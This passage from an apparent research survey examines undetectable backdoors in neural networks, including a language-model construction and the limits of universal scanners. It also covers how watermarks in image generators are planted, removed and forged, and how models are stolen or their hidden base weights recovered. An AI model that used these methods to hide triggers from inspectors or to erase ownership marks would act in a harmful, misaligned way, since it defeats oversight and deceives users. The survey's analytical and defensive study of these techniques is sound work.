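for some secret direction s and a known scale γ. An efficient solution would also give a quantum algorithm for finding short vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the difficulty of such lattice problems, but nobody has proved that they are hard.

The backdoor is replicable, because anyone who sees an input before and after activation can subtract one from the other to get k. The key may also give its owner little advantage. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with observing that people without the key can efficiently outperform its owner at finding inputs that fool the model.

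### The construction in working code

Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built the construction with ordinary Python libraries in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*. Their main model had 1,200 random features and 64 input numbers, and the key changed 10 of those numbers. The model was 68.8% accurate, compared with 68.4% for a clean model. The key changed 86.9% of predictions at first, and at least 99.8% after they required gᵢ · k to be closer to a half-integer.

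Six statistical tests, three on the random weights and three on the outputs, showed no significant difference between the backdoored and clean models. Two of the tests were repeated at ten combinations of model size and key length and again showed no significant difference.

This is weak evidence of undetectability. The tests look for general departures from a normal distribution or from a clean model's behaviour, and none of them searches for the secret direction. Collins and colleagues also compared two clean models to check that the tests were powerful enough, and again found no significant difference. This shows the tests rarely raise false alarms, but a test that never detects anything would give the same result. They acknowledge that their models, with at most 128 input numbers, may be too small for the hardness assumption to mean anything, and that they did not try an inspector who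 adapts to earlier answers.

A random key changed 49% of predictions, so an attacker without the real key would need only about two tries on average to change a label. This fits Christ and Gunn's observation.

### Other kinds of network

In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) extended white-box undetectability to neural networks trained by any method. They use program obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that it computes the same function but is very hard to understand. Under the standard they adopt, if two programs of equal size compute the same function, nobody can efficiently tell their obfuscated versions apart. Their backdoor is also non-replicable.

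But the proof assumes that honest developers obfuscate their models too, so the construction would not make a backdoored model indistinguishable from an ordinary, unobfuscated checkpoint. Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical, and Bogdanov and colleagues consider this kind of obfuscation far from practical.

Bogdanov and colleagues cover deep networks whose first layer is random, never trained, and compresses n input numbers into m. The later layers must not stretch or shrink differences too much. The attacker chooses a secret vector z and draws the first layer so that it nearly cancels z. The inputs x and x + z are then far apart but produce almost the same output, much as merging makes two different faces match. Under lattice assumptions, nobody without z can efficiently find a pair of inputs whose outputs are nearly as close, so knowing z does give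 the attacker an advantage here.

For a layer that compresses n numbers to m, even an inspector with unlimited computing power can distinguish the two kinds of model with an advantage of at most about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithms. If the layer compresses 10,000 numbers to 100, that limit is 0.1. This guarantee holds against more powerful inspectors than the 2022 guarantee does, but the advantage it allows is not negligible.

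Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, start from trained image classifiers, including vision transformers. They add a faint signal to the last layers along a secret direction and cover it with random noise. According to their proof, distinguishing this model from one with only the noise is at least as hard as Sparse PCA detection. That is the problem of deciding whether data vary slightly more than expected along an unknown direction that involves few coordinates. The backdoor succeeded more than 93% of the time on CIFAR-10, and three existing detectors did little better than guessing.

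The attack lowered accuracy by between 1.5 and 8.5 percentage points in tests. This seems to conflict with the guarantee, because the proof requires that the noise alone leave every answer unchanged. If the noise does leave them unchanged, an inspector who knows the original accuracy could notice a loss of 8 points. The proof concerns layers that grow without limit, so it may not apply to models as small as those tested.

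### Applying the proofs to image generators

Nobody seems to have published a proof that a backdoor in an image generator can be undetectable. *DisDet* (2024) studies how detectable triggered inputs to diffusion models are, but it proposes a detector and then an attack that evades it, not a proof. The closest proof, by Kalavasis and colleagues, is for language models and relies on a method for hiding messages in ordinary text.

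The signature argument would probably also apply to image generators, because it doesn't depend on the output being a label. A company that runs a generator as a service could add a signature checker that returns a planted picture when the prompt or the starting noise contains a valid signature. An auditor with only black-box access would have to forge a signature to see that picture.

The white-box proofs depend much more on the type of model. A generator's weights change throughout a long training run, so nobody expects them to look like fresh random numbers. The method of Choudhary and colleagues avoids this difficulty, and it alters fully connected layers, which the transformers in newer generators also contain. But a classifier's last layer only has to raise the score of one label, while a generator altered to draw a zebra has to change many parts of a picture consistently over many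 denoising steps. Nobody has shown that noise could hide such a change without spoiling ordinary pictures.

In two of the constructions, the attacker also has to control the random numbers used in training. A dishonest developer controls them, but someone who edits and re-uploads a finished checkpoint doesn't. A customer who pays for training could prevent this control by supplying the random numbers, or several parties could generate them jointly so that one honest party is enough to prevent it.

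The theorems also assume that the inspector has only one model and must decide whether its training was clean or backdoored. If the model is a re-uploaded copy of Stable Diffusion, the inspector can subtract the published weights. If the copy was backdoored with EvilEdit, the difference is a low-rank change. If it was backdoored with the attack by Choudhary and colleagues, the difference would look like noise, and deciding whether the noise hides a signal is again the Sparse PCA problem. A platform could still reject the file, since there is no obvious reason for ordinary fine-tuning to leave random noise in selected columns of a matrix.

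Under their assumptions, the theorems rule out a universal scanner, an efficient program that reads any model's weights and reliably decides whether it contains a backdoor. They don't prove that the backdoors described in earlier sections are undetectable. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that the face recognition edit of Zehavi and colleagues has no rigorous guarantee against detection in general, and neither does EvilEdit. The theorems also don't cover evidence gathered while a model is in use. Collins and colleagues note that an attacker who adds the same key to many inputs could leave a recognisable pattern in the operator's logs.

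### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to remove backdoors without knowing whether a model has any, using an older method for correcting faulty programs.

Suppose a program adds numbers correctly most of the time but might be wrong about 2 + 3. The user picks a random number, say 4, and asks for 2 + 4 and 3 − 4. The user then asks the program to add the answers, 6 and −1, and gets 5 without having asked for 2 + 3. Repeating this with other random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

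The same approach works for a model if the correct answers are close to a linear function of the input. To get the answer for a suspicious input, the defender chooses two random points on a line through it, runs the model on both, and extrapolates linearly from the two outputs. The defender repeats this and takes the median of the results. An attacker could defeat the method only by corrupting the model's answers on a large share of all inputs, which an ordinary accuracy test would reveal.

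The number of questions doesn't grow with the number of input dimensions n, but the error does. For a final error below δ, the basic version requires the model to be accurate to within δ/(20n) on most inputs. With 1,000 dimensions, that is δ/20,000. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* also covers polynomials and some functions of yes-or-no inputs, such as shallow decision trees. In every case, the defender must know what kind of function the correct answers follow, but not how the attacker changed the model.

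Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues had already proposed averaging a model's answers over noisy copies of the input. This fails if the attacker's change to the input isn't small compared with the noise, or if the attacker has corrupted the answers for everything near the chosen input. In the face recognition edit, for instance, slightly noisy copies of Anna's photograph are still photographs of Anna, so the model's answers for them are corrupted too.

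Neither method transfers easily to image generators. Adding a picture of a dog on a sofa to one of a cat in a garden doesn't produce a cat on a sofa, and averaging several pictures of a cat gives a blur. The closest equivalent is rewording every prompt before the model receives it, since this also doesn't require detecting the backdoor. Rewording can disable a trigger that depends on exact spelling, such as a Cyrillic "o", but SemBD's trigger is the meaning of a scene, so it would survive any rewording that preserves what the user asked for.

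## Watermarks carried in the weights

Watermarks are behaviour that owners hide in the weights of their own image generators. A watermark can show that a picture came from a certain model, or that somebody is running a stolen copy.

### Marks that leave the weights alone

Many watermarks come from the code around the model and leave its weights unchanged. A service can run each finished picture through a separate program that adds a faint pattern, or it can draw the starting noise from a secret distribution. To check for the noise-based mark, the owner estimates the noise a picture started from and tests whether it fits that distribution. Someone who downloads the checkpoint and runs it with other code gets unmarked pictures, so both methods suit hosted services, where the operator controls the code.

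Some marks in the starting noise are cryptographically undetectable to anyone without the key. Lee, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Removal Attack and Defense on AI-generated Content Latent-based Watermarking*, found that such a mark may still be easy to remove. In the most favourable setting, their attack needed only a fifteenth of the distortion required when adding random noise. They also proposed a defence and proved that, under certain conditions, no attack against it works better than adding random noise.

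A mark added by the code around one model can also end up in another model's weights. *BitMark for Infinity* (Kerner, Meintz and colleagues, 2025) marks the pictures of an autoregressive generator, without retraining it, by slightly favouring certain bit patterns during generation. About half of the patterns in an unmarked picture are on the favoured list, so a clearly higher share reveals the mark. When Kerner and colleagues trained other generators on marked pictures, those generators produced the mark too. A developer who trains on such pictures can therefore plant the mark in a model without knowing it, much as the users of Jang and colleagues' poisoned dataset planted a logo.

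### A string of bits in every picture

An owner who publishes a checkpoint cannot control the code people run it with, so the mark has to be in the weights. Stable Signature, a 2023 method by Fernandez and colleagues, puts it in the image decoder, which turns the finished latent into pixels. The owner jointly trains a network that hides a string of bits in pictures and an extractor that recovers it, then freezes the extractor and fine-tunes the decoder until the extractor recovers the same string, typically 48 bits, from every picture the decoder produces. Only the decoder changes, and the owner keeps the extractor private.

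The image decoder is a separate part of the generator, so a watermark stored there disappears if another decoder replaces it. AquaLoRA (2024) avoids this by putting a 48-bit string in the denoiser through a LoRA adapter that the owner merges into the weights.

Few extractors recover every bit correctly, so the owner has to decide how many matching bits are enough. If the extractor produces random bits for an unmarked picture, as if by tossing a fair coin 48 times, the probability that at least 41 agree with the owner's string is

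[C(48, 41) + C(48, 42) + … + C(48, 48)] / 2⁴⁸ = 87,825,941 / 281,474,976,710,656 ≈ 3.1 × 10⁻⁷

where C(48, 41) is the number of ways to choose 41 bits out of 48. That is about 3 in 10 million. Accepting 40 matches would raise it to 17 in 10 million, so 41 is the lowest threshold that keeps false matches below one in a million.

The bits a real extractor reads from unmarked pictures may not behave like independent, fair coin flips. If the 48 bits came in 24 pairs whose members always matched or failed together, a picture would need 21 matching pairs to pass, and the probability of a false match would rise to about 1 in 7,200. An owner should therefore also measure the false match rate on a large number of unmarked pictures.

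The risk of a false match also grows with the number of strings. If a company gives each of a million customers a copy with a different random string, an unmarked picture would match at least one customer's string about 27% of the time with a threshold of 41 bits. To bring this below one in a million, the company would have to require 47 matching bits, which allows only one error.

### A mark that records the prompt

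Kung, Waseda and colleagues (2026), in *AngelFingerprint*, replaced the fixed string with a record of the user's request. Their method is for editing photographs with written instructions, such as "change the tree into cherry blossom". A rank-96 LoRA adapter, merged into the denoiser of Stable Diffusion 3, hides the instruction's text vector (768 numbers) in the edited picture. A private extractor then estimates this vector from the pixels.

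The adapter and the extractor are trained together. Training rewards a recovered vector that is close to the right instruction and further from other instructions. It also penalises the denoiser for departing from the original model's estimates, both with and without an instruction. Without this penalty, the extractor did slightly better but the pictures were much worse. A fixed filter passes only medium-fine detail to the extractor, so that it can't infer the instruction from the picture's content.

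Given 200 possible instructions, the extractor ranked the right one first for 86% of pictures, and for none when the adapter was switched off. Programs that guess the instruction from the picture's content were right for 16% to 22.5%. The length of the recovered vector also shows whether a picture carries the mark. A cut-off on that length caught every marked picture and wrongly flagged 1% of unmarked ones, but the test used only 200 pictures in each group, too few to establish a false-alarm rate as low as one in a million.

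Kung and colleagues write that users can't find or remove the mark, because the released model looks like an ordinary fine-tuned one. That is plausible if users have only the released file. But the original weights of Stable Diffusion 3 are public, so a user could subtract them from the released weights to expose the merged adapter, though this wouldn't show what the adapter does.

### Secret prompts and a private classifier

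Other watermarks appear only when the owner tests for them. In WatermarkDM (2023), a secret trigger in the prompt makes the model draw a preset picture. In SleeperMark (2025), the picture still follows the rest of the prompt, but the trigger adds a hidden message that the owner's extractor recovers. Both methods' triggers are conspicuous. *Cert-LAS* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) scored prompts by how far their most surprising word departs from normal text, and both triggers scored about 96%.

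Cert-LAS uses an ordinary prompt, "a photo of a cat", and keeps a classifier secret instead. To classify a picture with a diffusion model, one adds noise to it, has the model estimate the noise once with the prompt "cat" and once with "dog", and chooses the label that gives the smaller error. Qi and colleagues train the generator so that its cats still look like cats to people, but the secret classifier gives "dog" a slightly higher probability than "cat", with a target of 55% to 45%. A second term in the training objective keeps the pictures close to those of the original model.

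To test a suspect model, the verifier adds random noise to its weights many times, generates cat images with each noisy copy and counts how often the classifier gives them the planted label. An unmarked reference model goes through the same procedure. In the main tests, the reference model's images got the planted label 12.5% of the time, and the verifier judged a suspect to be marked if its rate exceeded 42.6%. An unmarked SDXL reached 31.2%, which is below the threshold but fairly close to it.

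### What Cert-LAS guarantees

Qi and colleagues prove that small changes to the weights can't remove the mark. Let δ_l be the change to layer l, and σ_l the strength of the noise that the verifier adds to that layer. The size of the whole change is

‖δ‖_σ = √( Σ_l ‖δ_l‖² / σ_l² )

so a change counts for less in layers that receive more noise. Verification at the 5% significance level is guaranteed for every change of size R or less, provided that R satisfies

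Σ_j (s_j − s_{j−1}) · Φ(Φ⁻¹(P_j) − R/k) > τ

Here s₀ = 0, and s₁, s₂, … are increasing shares of pictures. P_j is a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy of the marked model gets the planted label for at least a share s_j of its pictures. Φ is the normal distribution function, k scales all the noise levels together, and τ is the acceptance threshold. The proof works because a small change to the weights barely shifts the distribution of noisy copies, so most noisy copies of the altered model could equally have come from the marked one.

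For example, suppose k = 1 and τ = 0.426, and 95% of noisy copies get the planted label for at least 90% of their pictures. The condition becomes 0.9 · Φ(1.645 − R) > 0.426, which holds for R up to about 1.71. Qi and colleagues report a radius of 1.48 for k = 1.

This radius is tiny. The average noise level is 0.01, and if every layer had that level, the guarantee would cover a total change of 0.0148 (the square root of the summed squares). Spread evenly over 860 million weights, that is about 0.0000005 per weight. A single step of fine-tuning with Adam, a common training algorithm, at a learning rate of 0.00001 can move each weight about twenty times as far. So the theorem doesn't guarantee that the mark survives fine-tuning, and any evidence that it does has to come from experiments.

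The guarantee also applies only if the verifier has the suspect model's weights, because the noise is added to them. Qi and colleagues imagine a trusted authority that obtains the weights through legal channels. An owner who can only submit prompts can still look for the planted label, but without any guarantee.

### How well the marks survive

Qi and colleagues put the marks in Stable Diffusion v1.4 and compared how often a test with a nominal false match rate of one in a million still recognised them after fine-tuning and deliberate attacks. The fine-tuning changed all of the denoiser's weights for 2,000 steps on one of four datasets. For the attacks, they optimised a weight change of limited size against each mark.

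| Watermark | FID (unmarked model: 25.23) | Recognised after fine-tuning | After a deliberate change of size 0.4 | After one of size 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WatermarkDM | 26.27 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SleeperMark | 25.85 | 98.4% to 99.5% | 86.1% | 0% |
| Cert-LAS, no noise added in testing | 25.91 | 98.7% to 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Cert-LAS, with noise | 25.91 | 99.1% to 100% | 100% | 96.5% |

The last two rows show the same model tested in two ways. Cert-LAS resists deliberate removal only if the verifier can add noise to the weights, so SleeperMark worked better in these tests for an owner who can only use prompts. The 96.5% also comes from a sensitive test that counts tiny shifts in the classifier's confidence. The guarantee uses a test that counts only the labels, and verification by that test succeeded in about 67% of attempts after the largest change.

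AngelFingerprint weakened faster. Kung and colleagues fine-tuned the marked model with a new adapter on 20 pictures, as a user unaware of the mark might. The extractor's success rate fell from 86% to 84% after 50 steps and to 57.5% after 300, still far above the 0.5% expected from guessing.

Quantisation stores weights with fewer bits to save memory. AngelFingerprint's success rate did not drop at 8 bits per weight. It fell to 50.5% at 4 bits, but the editor was also useless at that setting. The Cert-LAS mark also survived moderate quantisation and pruning. It weakened markedly only at 4 bits, where the pictures had deteriorated too.

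These watermarks usually reduce picture quality only slightly. Cert-LAS raised FID by 0.68. AngelFingerprint leaves a faint grid-like texture, and its FID against real photographs was 164.8, compared with 158.6 for the original model. Both figures are high partly because the test set was small. The mark survived moderate JPEG compression and cropping, but another common image operation reduced the extractor's accuracy to chance.

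Neither group tested merging a marked model with another model. Averaging a marked checkpoint with an unmarked one would halve the change that carries the mark. The mark might then fade as abruptly as the PoisonLoRA backdoor did at reduced strength. Averaging would probably also change the weights far more than the Cert-LAS guarantee covers.

### Removal without the extractor

Wu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *When There Is No Decoder*, asked whether an attacker who cannot even query the owner's extractor can remove a 48-bit mark of the Stable Signature type. They altered the weights of a marked model in 13 different settings. The owner's extractor then read an average of 64% to 89% of the bits correctly, depending on the setting. In 11 of the 13 settings, the average was below the 41 bits (about 85%) needed for a false match rate under one in a million.

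In most of these settings, the weight change weakened the mark without erasing it, as the pictures still matched more than the roughly 50% of bits expected of an unmarked picture. If the owner lowered the threshold to 31 of 48 bits, or about 65%, to detect the weakened mark, the test would wrongly accept 3% of unmarked pictures. Combining several pictures might not help much, because the altered model may get the same bits wrong every time.

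The paper's abstract reports a stronger result, a bit accuracy of 47.92%. That figure must come from attacks on finished pictures, because none of the weight changes brought the average below 63.75%. For the attack that Wu and colleagues recommend, the clearest figure is 49.1%, averaged over only 20 pictures. The processed pictures had an FID of 78.3.

They also write that altering the weights causes no noticeable loss of quality, but their own FIDs suggest that it does. FID was between 42 and 57 in the five settings that left fewer than 72% of the bits correct, and between 13 and 38 in the other eight. As a defence, they combined several slightly noisy readings of each picture, which raised the accuracy by up to 9 percentage points. In one case it rose from 74.4% to 83.1%, still just short of 41 bits.

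### Forged marks

Forging a mark does more than deprive the owner of evidence, as removing one does, because it creates false evidence that can get the wrong model blamed. For instance, someone who wants to discredit a company could put its mark on a disturbing picture that its model never produced. With AngelFingerprint, a forger could also make the picture appear to record a particular instruction.

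A low false match rate gives no protection against forgery, because the calculation assumes that unmarked pictures produce random bits, and a forger chooses the bits. Forgery seems harder than removal, because an attacker can remove a 48-bit mark by spoiling any 8 bits, whereas a forger has to get at least 41 right. But every picture from a marked model contains the same string, so a forger can study as many examples as they like.

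Forged marks could also harm the owner's next model. Kerner and colleagues designed BitMark so that a company can keep its own generated pictures out of its future training data. They point out that an attacker may want to stop the company from using real photographs, and forging the mark on those photographs would make the company's filter reject them.

The published tests give little evidence about how hard forgery is. Kung and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test pictures made to deceive their extractor. Qi and colleagues replaced the private classifier with five others, and none of them recognised the Cert-LAS mark. They conclude that an adversary can't forge the mark with a substitute classifier, but the test shows only that a stranger can't detect it without the right one. They didn't test whether someone who has the right classifier could train the same mark into an unrelated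 model, and nothing in the method seems to prevent that. In the main tests, the "private" classifier appears to be an ordinary copy of Stable Diffusion v1.4, which anyone can download. An owner who wants protection against forgery would need a classifier that nobody else has.

A thief could also add a second mark to a stolen model and claim to own it. Both marks might then pass their tests, so someone would have to establish which came first.

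### Is a watermark a backdoor?

SleeperMark fits the technical description of a backdoor because it has a secret trigger and its training has the same two aims as an attacker's. Qi and colleagues call this family of methods "backdoor-based" watermarking.

Marks that appear in every picture, such as those of Stable Signature and AquaLoRA, have no trigger and are closer to the trigger-free logos of Jang and colleagues. Kung and colleagues' mark also appears in every edit, but they call it a backdoor in one caption. Cert-LAS resembles targeted misclassification because it makes a classifier mistake cats for dogs, but the classifier's weights stay the same and only the owner relies on its answers.

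Watermarks differ from attacks in three ways that can't be seen in the weights. The owner has the authority to change the model, whereas an attacker who edits and re-uploads someone else's checkpoint doesn't. The owner can also tell users that a mark exists and what it records without revealing the key. Finally, an ownership mark is meant to harm only people who misuse the model, while a backdoor harms users or people who trust the pictures.

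An inspector who finds a hidden response to an odd phrase can't tell from the model alone whether it is a watermark, so the uploader of a malicious checkpoint could claim that it is. The uploader could reasonably be asked to show an independent auditor, in confidence, how the mark works. The auditor could then confirm that the trigger produces only an identifying signal and doesn't, for example, turn cats into zebras. This wouldn't rule out a second trigger that the uploader hasn't disclosed.

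### A hidden mark that identifies users

Owning a model doesn't settle whether it's acceptable to hide a mark in it that is aimed at users. Suppose a company gives each customer a copy that puts a different string in its images, and doesn't tell them. This is realistic, since Qi and colleagues describe existing methods that fine-tune a separate image decoder for each user. Even if the company only wants to trace faked photographs, the string also identifies a customer who publishes a political cartoon anonymously. With a loose matching threshold, it could also point to somebody who had nothing to do with the picture.

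Such a mark is weight manipulation, because users don't know about it, but it isn't a backdoor, because it has no trigger. It can also harm people who have done nothing wrong. In its secrecy and this potential harm, it is closer to an attack than SleeperMark is, if SleeperMark's owner announces it.

AngelFingerprint is a milder case. It records the instruction and not the user, but an instruction can contain a name or other private details, and anyone who has the extractor can test guesses about what the user typed. Kung and colleagues intend providers to release the marked model as an ordinary fine-tuned one. The argument for secrecy is that people planning to misuse an editor would avoid one they knew kept a record. But if the mark is as hard to remove as Kung and colleagues believe, announcing it should do the provider little harm. Their fine-tuning test can't show whether the mark is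 that hard to remove, because they assumed that the person fine-tuning the model didn't know about it.

### A cleaner that erases a legitimate mark

The opposite problem arises when a careful user runs a backdoor remover on a model with a legitimate watermark. A program that looks for hidden triggers can't determine who planted them. Qi and colleagues didn't test their marks against such a program. Judging by their designs, SleeperMark is the most exposed, because its trigger stands out in a prompt and its behaviour is what the program is built to remove. Cert-LAS has no unusual prompt to flag. Stable Signature would probably survive a tool like TNC-Detox, which retrains only the denoiser and leaves the image decoder unchanged.

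If a removal program erases the mark, it has done what the user wanted, and the owner has lost a means of proving theft. The user hasn't necessarily done anything wrong, since anyone who receives a model with an unexplained hidden behaviour has good reason to remove it. It is different if the owner disclosed the mark and the licence forbids removing it. Disclosing the mark and publishing a checksum of the official file also helps the owner, because users can then confirm that nobody else has altered the checkpoint and have less reason to run a removal program.

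## Stolen models and proof of ownership

An owner who planted no watermark, or whose watermark a thief has erased, needs other evidence that a suspect model is stolen. Which evidence can exist depends on the form of the theft:

- Copying the weight file. An employee, an intruder or a careless upload lets the checkpoint out.
- Breaking a licence. The owner publishes the weights on certain conditions and somebody ignores them, for instance by selling access to a model meant only for research.
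- Imitation. An outsider sends prompts to a hosted generator, collects the pictures and trains another model on them. Wang and Luan call this model extraction.
- Reconstruction. Somebody computes weights that the owner never released from weights that the owner did release.

*Holmes* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) classes the first two as white-box stealing, because the thief holds the weights in both cases. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025) lists extraction among eleven kinds of attack. It also matches Rowhammer with extraction in an official US classification, since memory faults can reveal weights as well as alter them.

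All four breach confidentiality, though a licence breach is the mildest case because no secret gets out. Theft need not change any weights, so the owner may not notice it. A matching checksum identifies an exact copy, but changing even one weight changes the checksum, so a useful ownership test has to recognise an altered copy.

A thief who copies a hosted model's weights also gains white-box access, and can then plant a backdoor in the copy and publish it.

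### Documented leaks

The best known leak in image generation concerns NovelAI, a subscription service that began offering pictures on 3 October 2022, and is usually dated to the same month. In a takedown notice that GitHub (2022) filed under 30 November, NovelAI's owner, Anlatan, complained that a user was distributing its "model and development code", for the second time. According to Anlatan, the user's repository contained server software from a private repository and links for downloading the rest. Anlatan also listed 23 copies of the repository made by other users. The notice is good evidence that the files were circulating, but Anlatan didn't say in it when or how they leaked.

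NovelAI later published the weights of its oldest anime model, which may well be the one that leaked, for research and personal use. The repository apparently dates from August 2024. The model is a modified Stable Diffusion 1.4, and NovelAI released only the denoiser and the image decoder because users can take the other parts from the public original. The owner of a model derived from Stable Diffusion 1.4 can't prove theft by showing that a suspect model resembles it, because every other descendant of Stable Diffusion 1.4 does too.

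Stable Diffusion also reportedly leaked on the forum 4chan shortly before its planned release. The AI Incident Database entry *Stable Diffusion Abused by 4chan Users to Deepfake Celebrity Porn* gives the date as 17 August 2022 and relies on a single report. The developers were about to publish the weights anyway, so they mainly lost control of the timing.

The prominent accusation of model imitation concerns a language model, Anthropic's Claude. OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026), an AI-written summary of press coverage, reports that Anthropic accused Chinese firms of using large networks of accounts to extract Claude's capabilities. No comparable public accusation about an image generator seems to exist.

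### Recovering a base that nobody released

A company might keep a model secret but publish several versions of it, each with a different LoRA adapter merged into the weights. *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen, 2024) presents a method, Spectral DeTuning, that recovers the secret model's weights from several of these versions. A single version isn't enough to separate the adapter from the base.

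Two versions are not enough. Let W be a hidden weight matrix, and let the company publish

W₁ = W + M₁ and W₂ = W + M₂

where M₁ and M₂ have rank at most r. Now take the false candidate W′ = W + M₁ + M₂. Then W₁ = W′ − M₂ and W₂ = W′ − M₁, so both versions again differ from the candidate by a matrix of rank at most r. Nothing in the two published matrices favours W over W′, and infinitely many other candidates usually fit as well.

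For example, let W be a 3-by-3 matrix with 1, 1, 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Two published versions have the diagonals 2, 1, 1 and 1, 2, 1. Each differs from W in one entry, which is a change of rank 1, but each also differs in one entry from a false candidate with the diagonal 2, 2, 1. A third version with the diagonal 1, 1, 2 rules out the false candidate, because the two differ in all three entries, a change of rank 3. W is the only matrix within rank 1 of all three versions. In exact arithmetic, three versions are always enough if each change has rank r and the changes act in fully independent directions. Real adapters may share directions, and a search can get stuck before it reaches the answer, so more versions help in practice.

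Spectral DeTuning looks for the W and M₁ to M_n that minimise

Σ ‖W_i − (W + M_i)‖², with the rank of every M_i at most r.

The method first estimates W as the average of the published matrices. It subtracts this estimate from each version and keeps only the r strongest directions of the difference as the estimate of M_i. Then it subtracts each M_i from its version, averages the results to get a better W, and repeats. Horwitz and colleagues start with r = 1 and increase it whenever progress stalls. The method needs no pictures and never runs the model.

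They used models whose bases are public, so that they could check the result. For Stable Diffusion they took adapters from Civitai. The errors below are typical differences per weight from the true base, converted from the logarithmic averages that Horwitz and colleagues report:

| Model | Versions used | Error of one published version | Error of the recovered base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer (image classifier) | 5 | 5 × 10⁻³ | 1 × 10⁻⁸ |
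| Stable Diffusion v1.5 | 5 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Mistral 7B (language model), after one round of fine-tuning | 12 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Mistral 7B, after a second round | 8 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 9 × 10⁻¹² |

A logarithmic average gives little weight to the few layers where the search fails, but the generated images also show that the recovery was close. The perceptual distance (LPIPS) between images from the original and the recovered Stable Diffusion was 0.009, compared with 0.482 when the five versions were simply averaged. Recovery becomes harder as the rank rises. With the number of versions fixed, recovery errors for the vision transformer were far larger at rank 32 than at rank 8.

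Spectral DeTuning recovers only what the published versions have in common, so a change made to all of them, such as one that stops the model from drawing certain things, stays in the recovered base. The method also fails if the company fine-tuned every weight, because the differences from the base are then not low-rank. Horwitz and colleagues leave that case open, and nobody seems to have published a solution since. In 2024 they knew of no company that had released a family of models vulnerable to the method, and of no defence against it.

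The method also threatens one use of watermarks. If a company merges a different marking adapter into each customer's copy, several customers could pool their copies, recover the unmarked base and share it. Only the parts common to all the marks would remain. An inspector could also use the method when a model's original is missing, reconstructing a reference copy from several merged versions to see what each uploader changed.

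### Imitation through queries

Imitating a classifier is a well-studied attack. The thief sends it images, records its answers and trains a substitute on them. The images don't have to be real. *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025) uses images generated by diffusion services, which reduces the number of queries to the classifier. The paper doesn't cover how to copy the image generator itself.

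A classifier may return a probability for every label, whereas a generator returns one random sample of the images it could have produced. But each image is a complete training example, because the thief already has the prompt to use as its caption. To copy a whole generator, the thief would need images covering the subjects, styles and combinations that users might ask for. A thief who wants only one distinctive style could probably train an adapter for an open model on far fewer images.

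There is little direct evidence on whole generators. In *Membership is Ownership*, Jiang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested their ownership check by generating 50,000 pictures with a small diffusion model and training a new one on them from scratch. Training ran for 100,000 steps of 128 pictures each, so each picture was used about 256 times. They didn't report how good the new model's pictures were or how closely they matched the old model's.

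The pictures were also only 32 pixels wide and involved no prompts. Each has 3,072 numbers, compared with 786,432 for a colour picture 512 pixels wide. At an assumed price of 4 cents a picture, 50,000 pictures from a commercial service would cost $2,000 and 10 million would cost $400,000. Nobody seems to have shown whether a good copy of a text-to-image model requires closer to 50,000 pictures or 10 million.

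Operators of classifiers can make imitation harder by rounding the probabilities, adding noise to them or returning only the top label. Zhu and colleagues warn that such measures can harm the service and fail against a thief who adapts. A picture service has less to withhold, because customers pay for the picture itself. It can limit the number of pictures per account, but a thief can get around this by using many accounts.

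A copy trained on pictures collected from a model learns only the behaviour that appears in those pictures. If the thief never types the trigger of a backdoor or a watermark, the copy probably won't respond to it. A signal in every picture is more likely to carry over, as Kerner and colleagues found with BitMark.

### Recognising a model by its training pictures

Jiang and colleagues propose an ownership test that embeds nothing in the model. It relies on memorisation, the tendency of a diffusion model to reconstruct its training pictures slightly better than other pictures. The owner keeps some of the training pictures secret as an evidence set. If a suspect model has also memorised them, it was probably derived from the owner's.

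To score a picture, the verifier adds noise to it, uses the suspect's denoiser to estimate the noise, and reconstructs the clean picture from that estimate in one step. The score is based on the mean squared difference between the reconstruction and the original. The verifier repeats this at 50 random noise levels and takes the 25th percentile, because the difference between seen and unseen pictures is clearest where the reconstruction is good.

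Some pictures are easy to reconstruct even for a model that has never seen them, so the verifier sets a separate threshold for each picture. It trains 50 small networks on similar pictures from outside the owner's training data to predict the score each picture would get if the model had never seen it. From these predictions, it sets the threshold so that an unseen picture scores below it with a probability of only α = 0.1%. A score below the threshold counts as a hit.

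The null hypothesis is that the suspect has no special memory of the evidence set:

H₀: r ≤ α

where r is the suspect's true hit rate on evidence pictures. The verifier rejects H₀ if the observed number of hits would have a probability below one in a million at r = α. With 5,000 evidence pictures, about 5 hits would occur by chance, and 20 are enough to reject H₀.

Under a second condition, the owner's model must reconstruct the evidence pictures better than public reference models do, again at a significance level of one in a million. The average difference in score must also exceed twice the standard deviation of the differences. This condition, which does not involve the suspect, is meant to stop an owner from using pictures that other models reconstruct equally well.

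Jiang and colleagues trained models from scratch on four datasets. The hit rates on training pictures ranged from 72.9% to 99.3%. They then altered the model trained on CIFAR-10 and ran the test again:

| Suspect | Hit rate at α = 0.1% |
|---|---|
| Unaltered copy | 75.3% |
| After 500 steps of ordinary fine-tuning | 75.4% |
| After 500 steps of fine-tuning that reshapes its outputs | 75.5% |
| With slight noise added to the weights | 74.4% |
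| With ten times as much noise | 79.6% |
| New model trained on 50,000 of its pictures | 0.0% |

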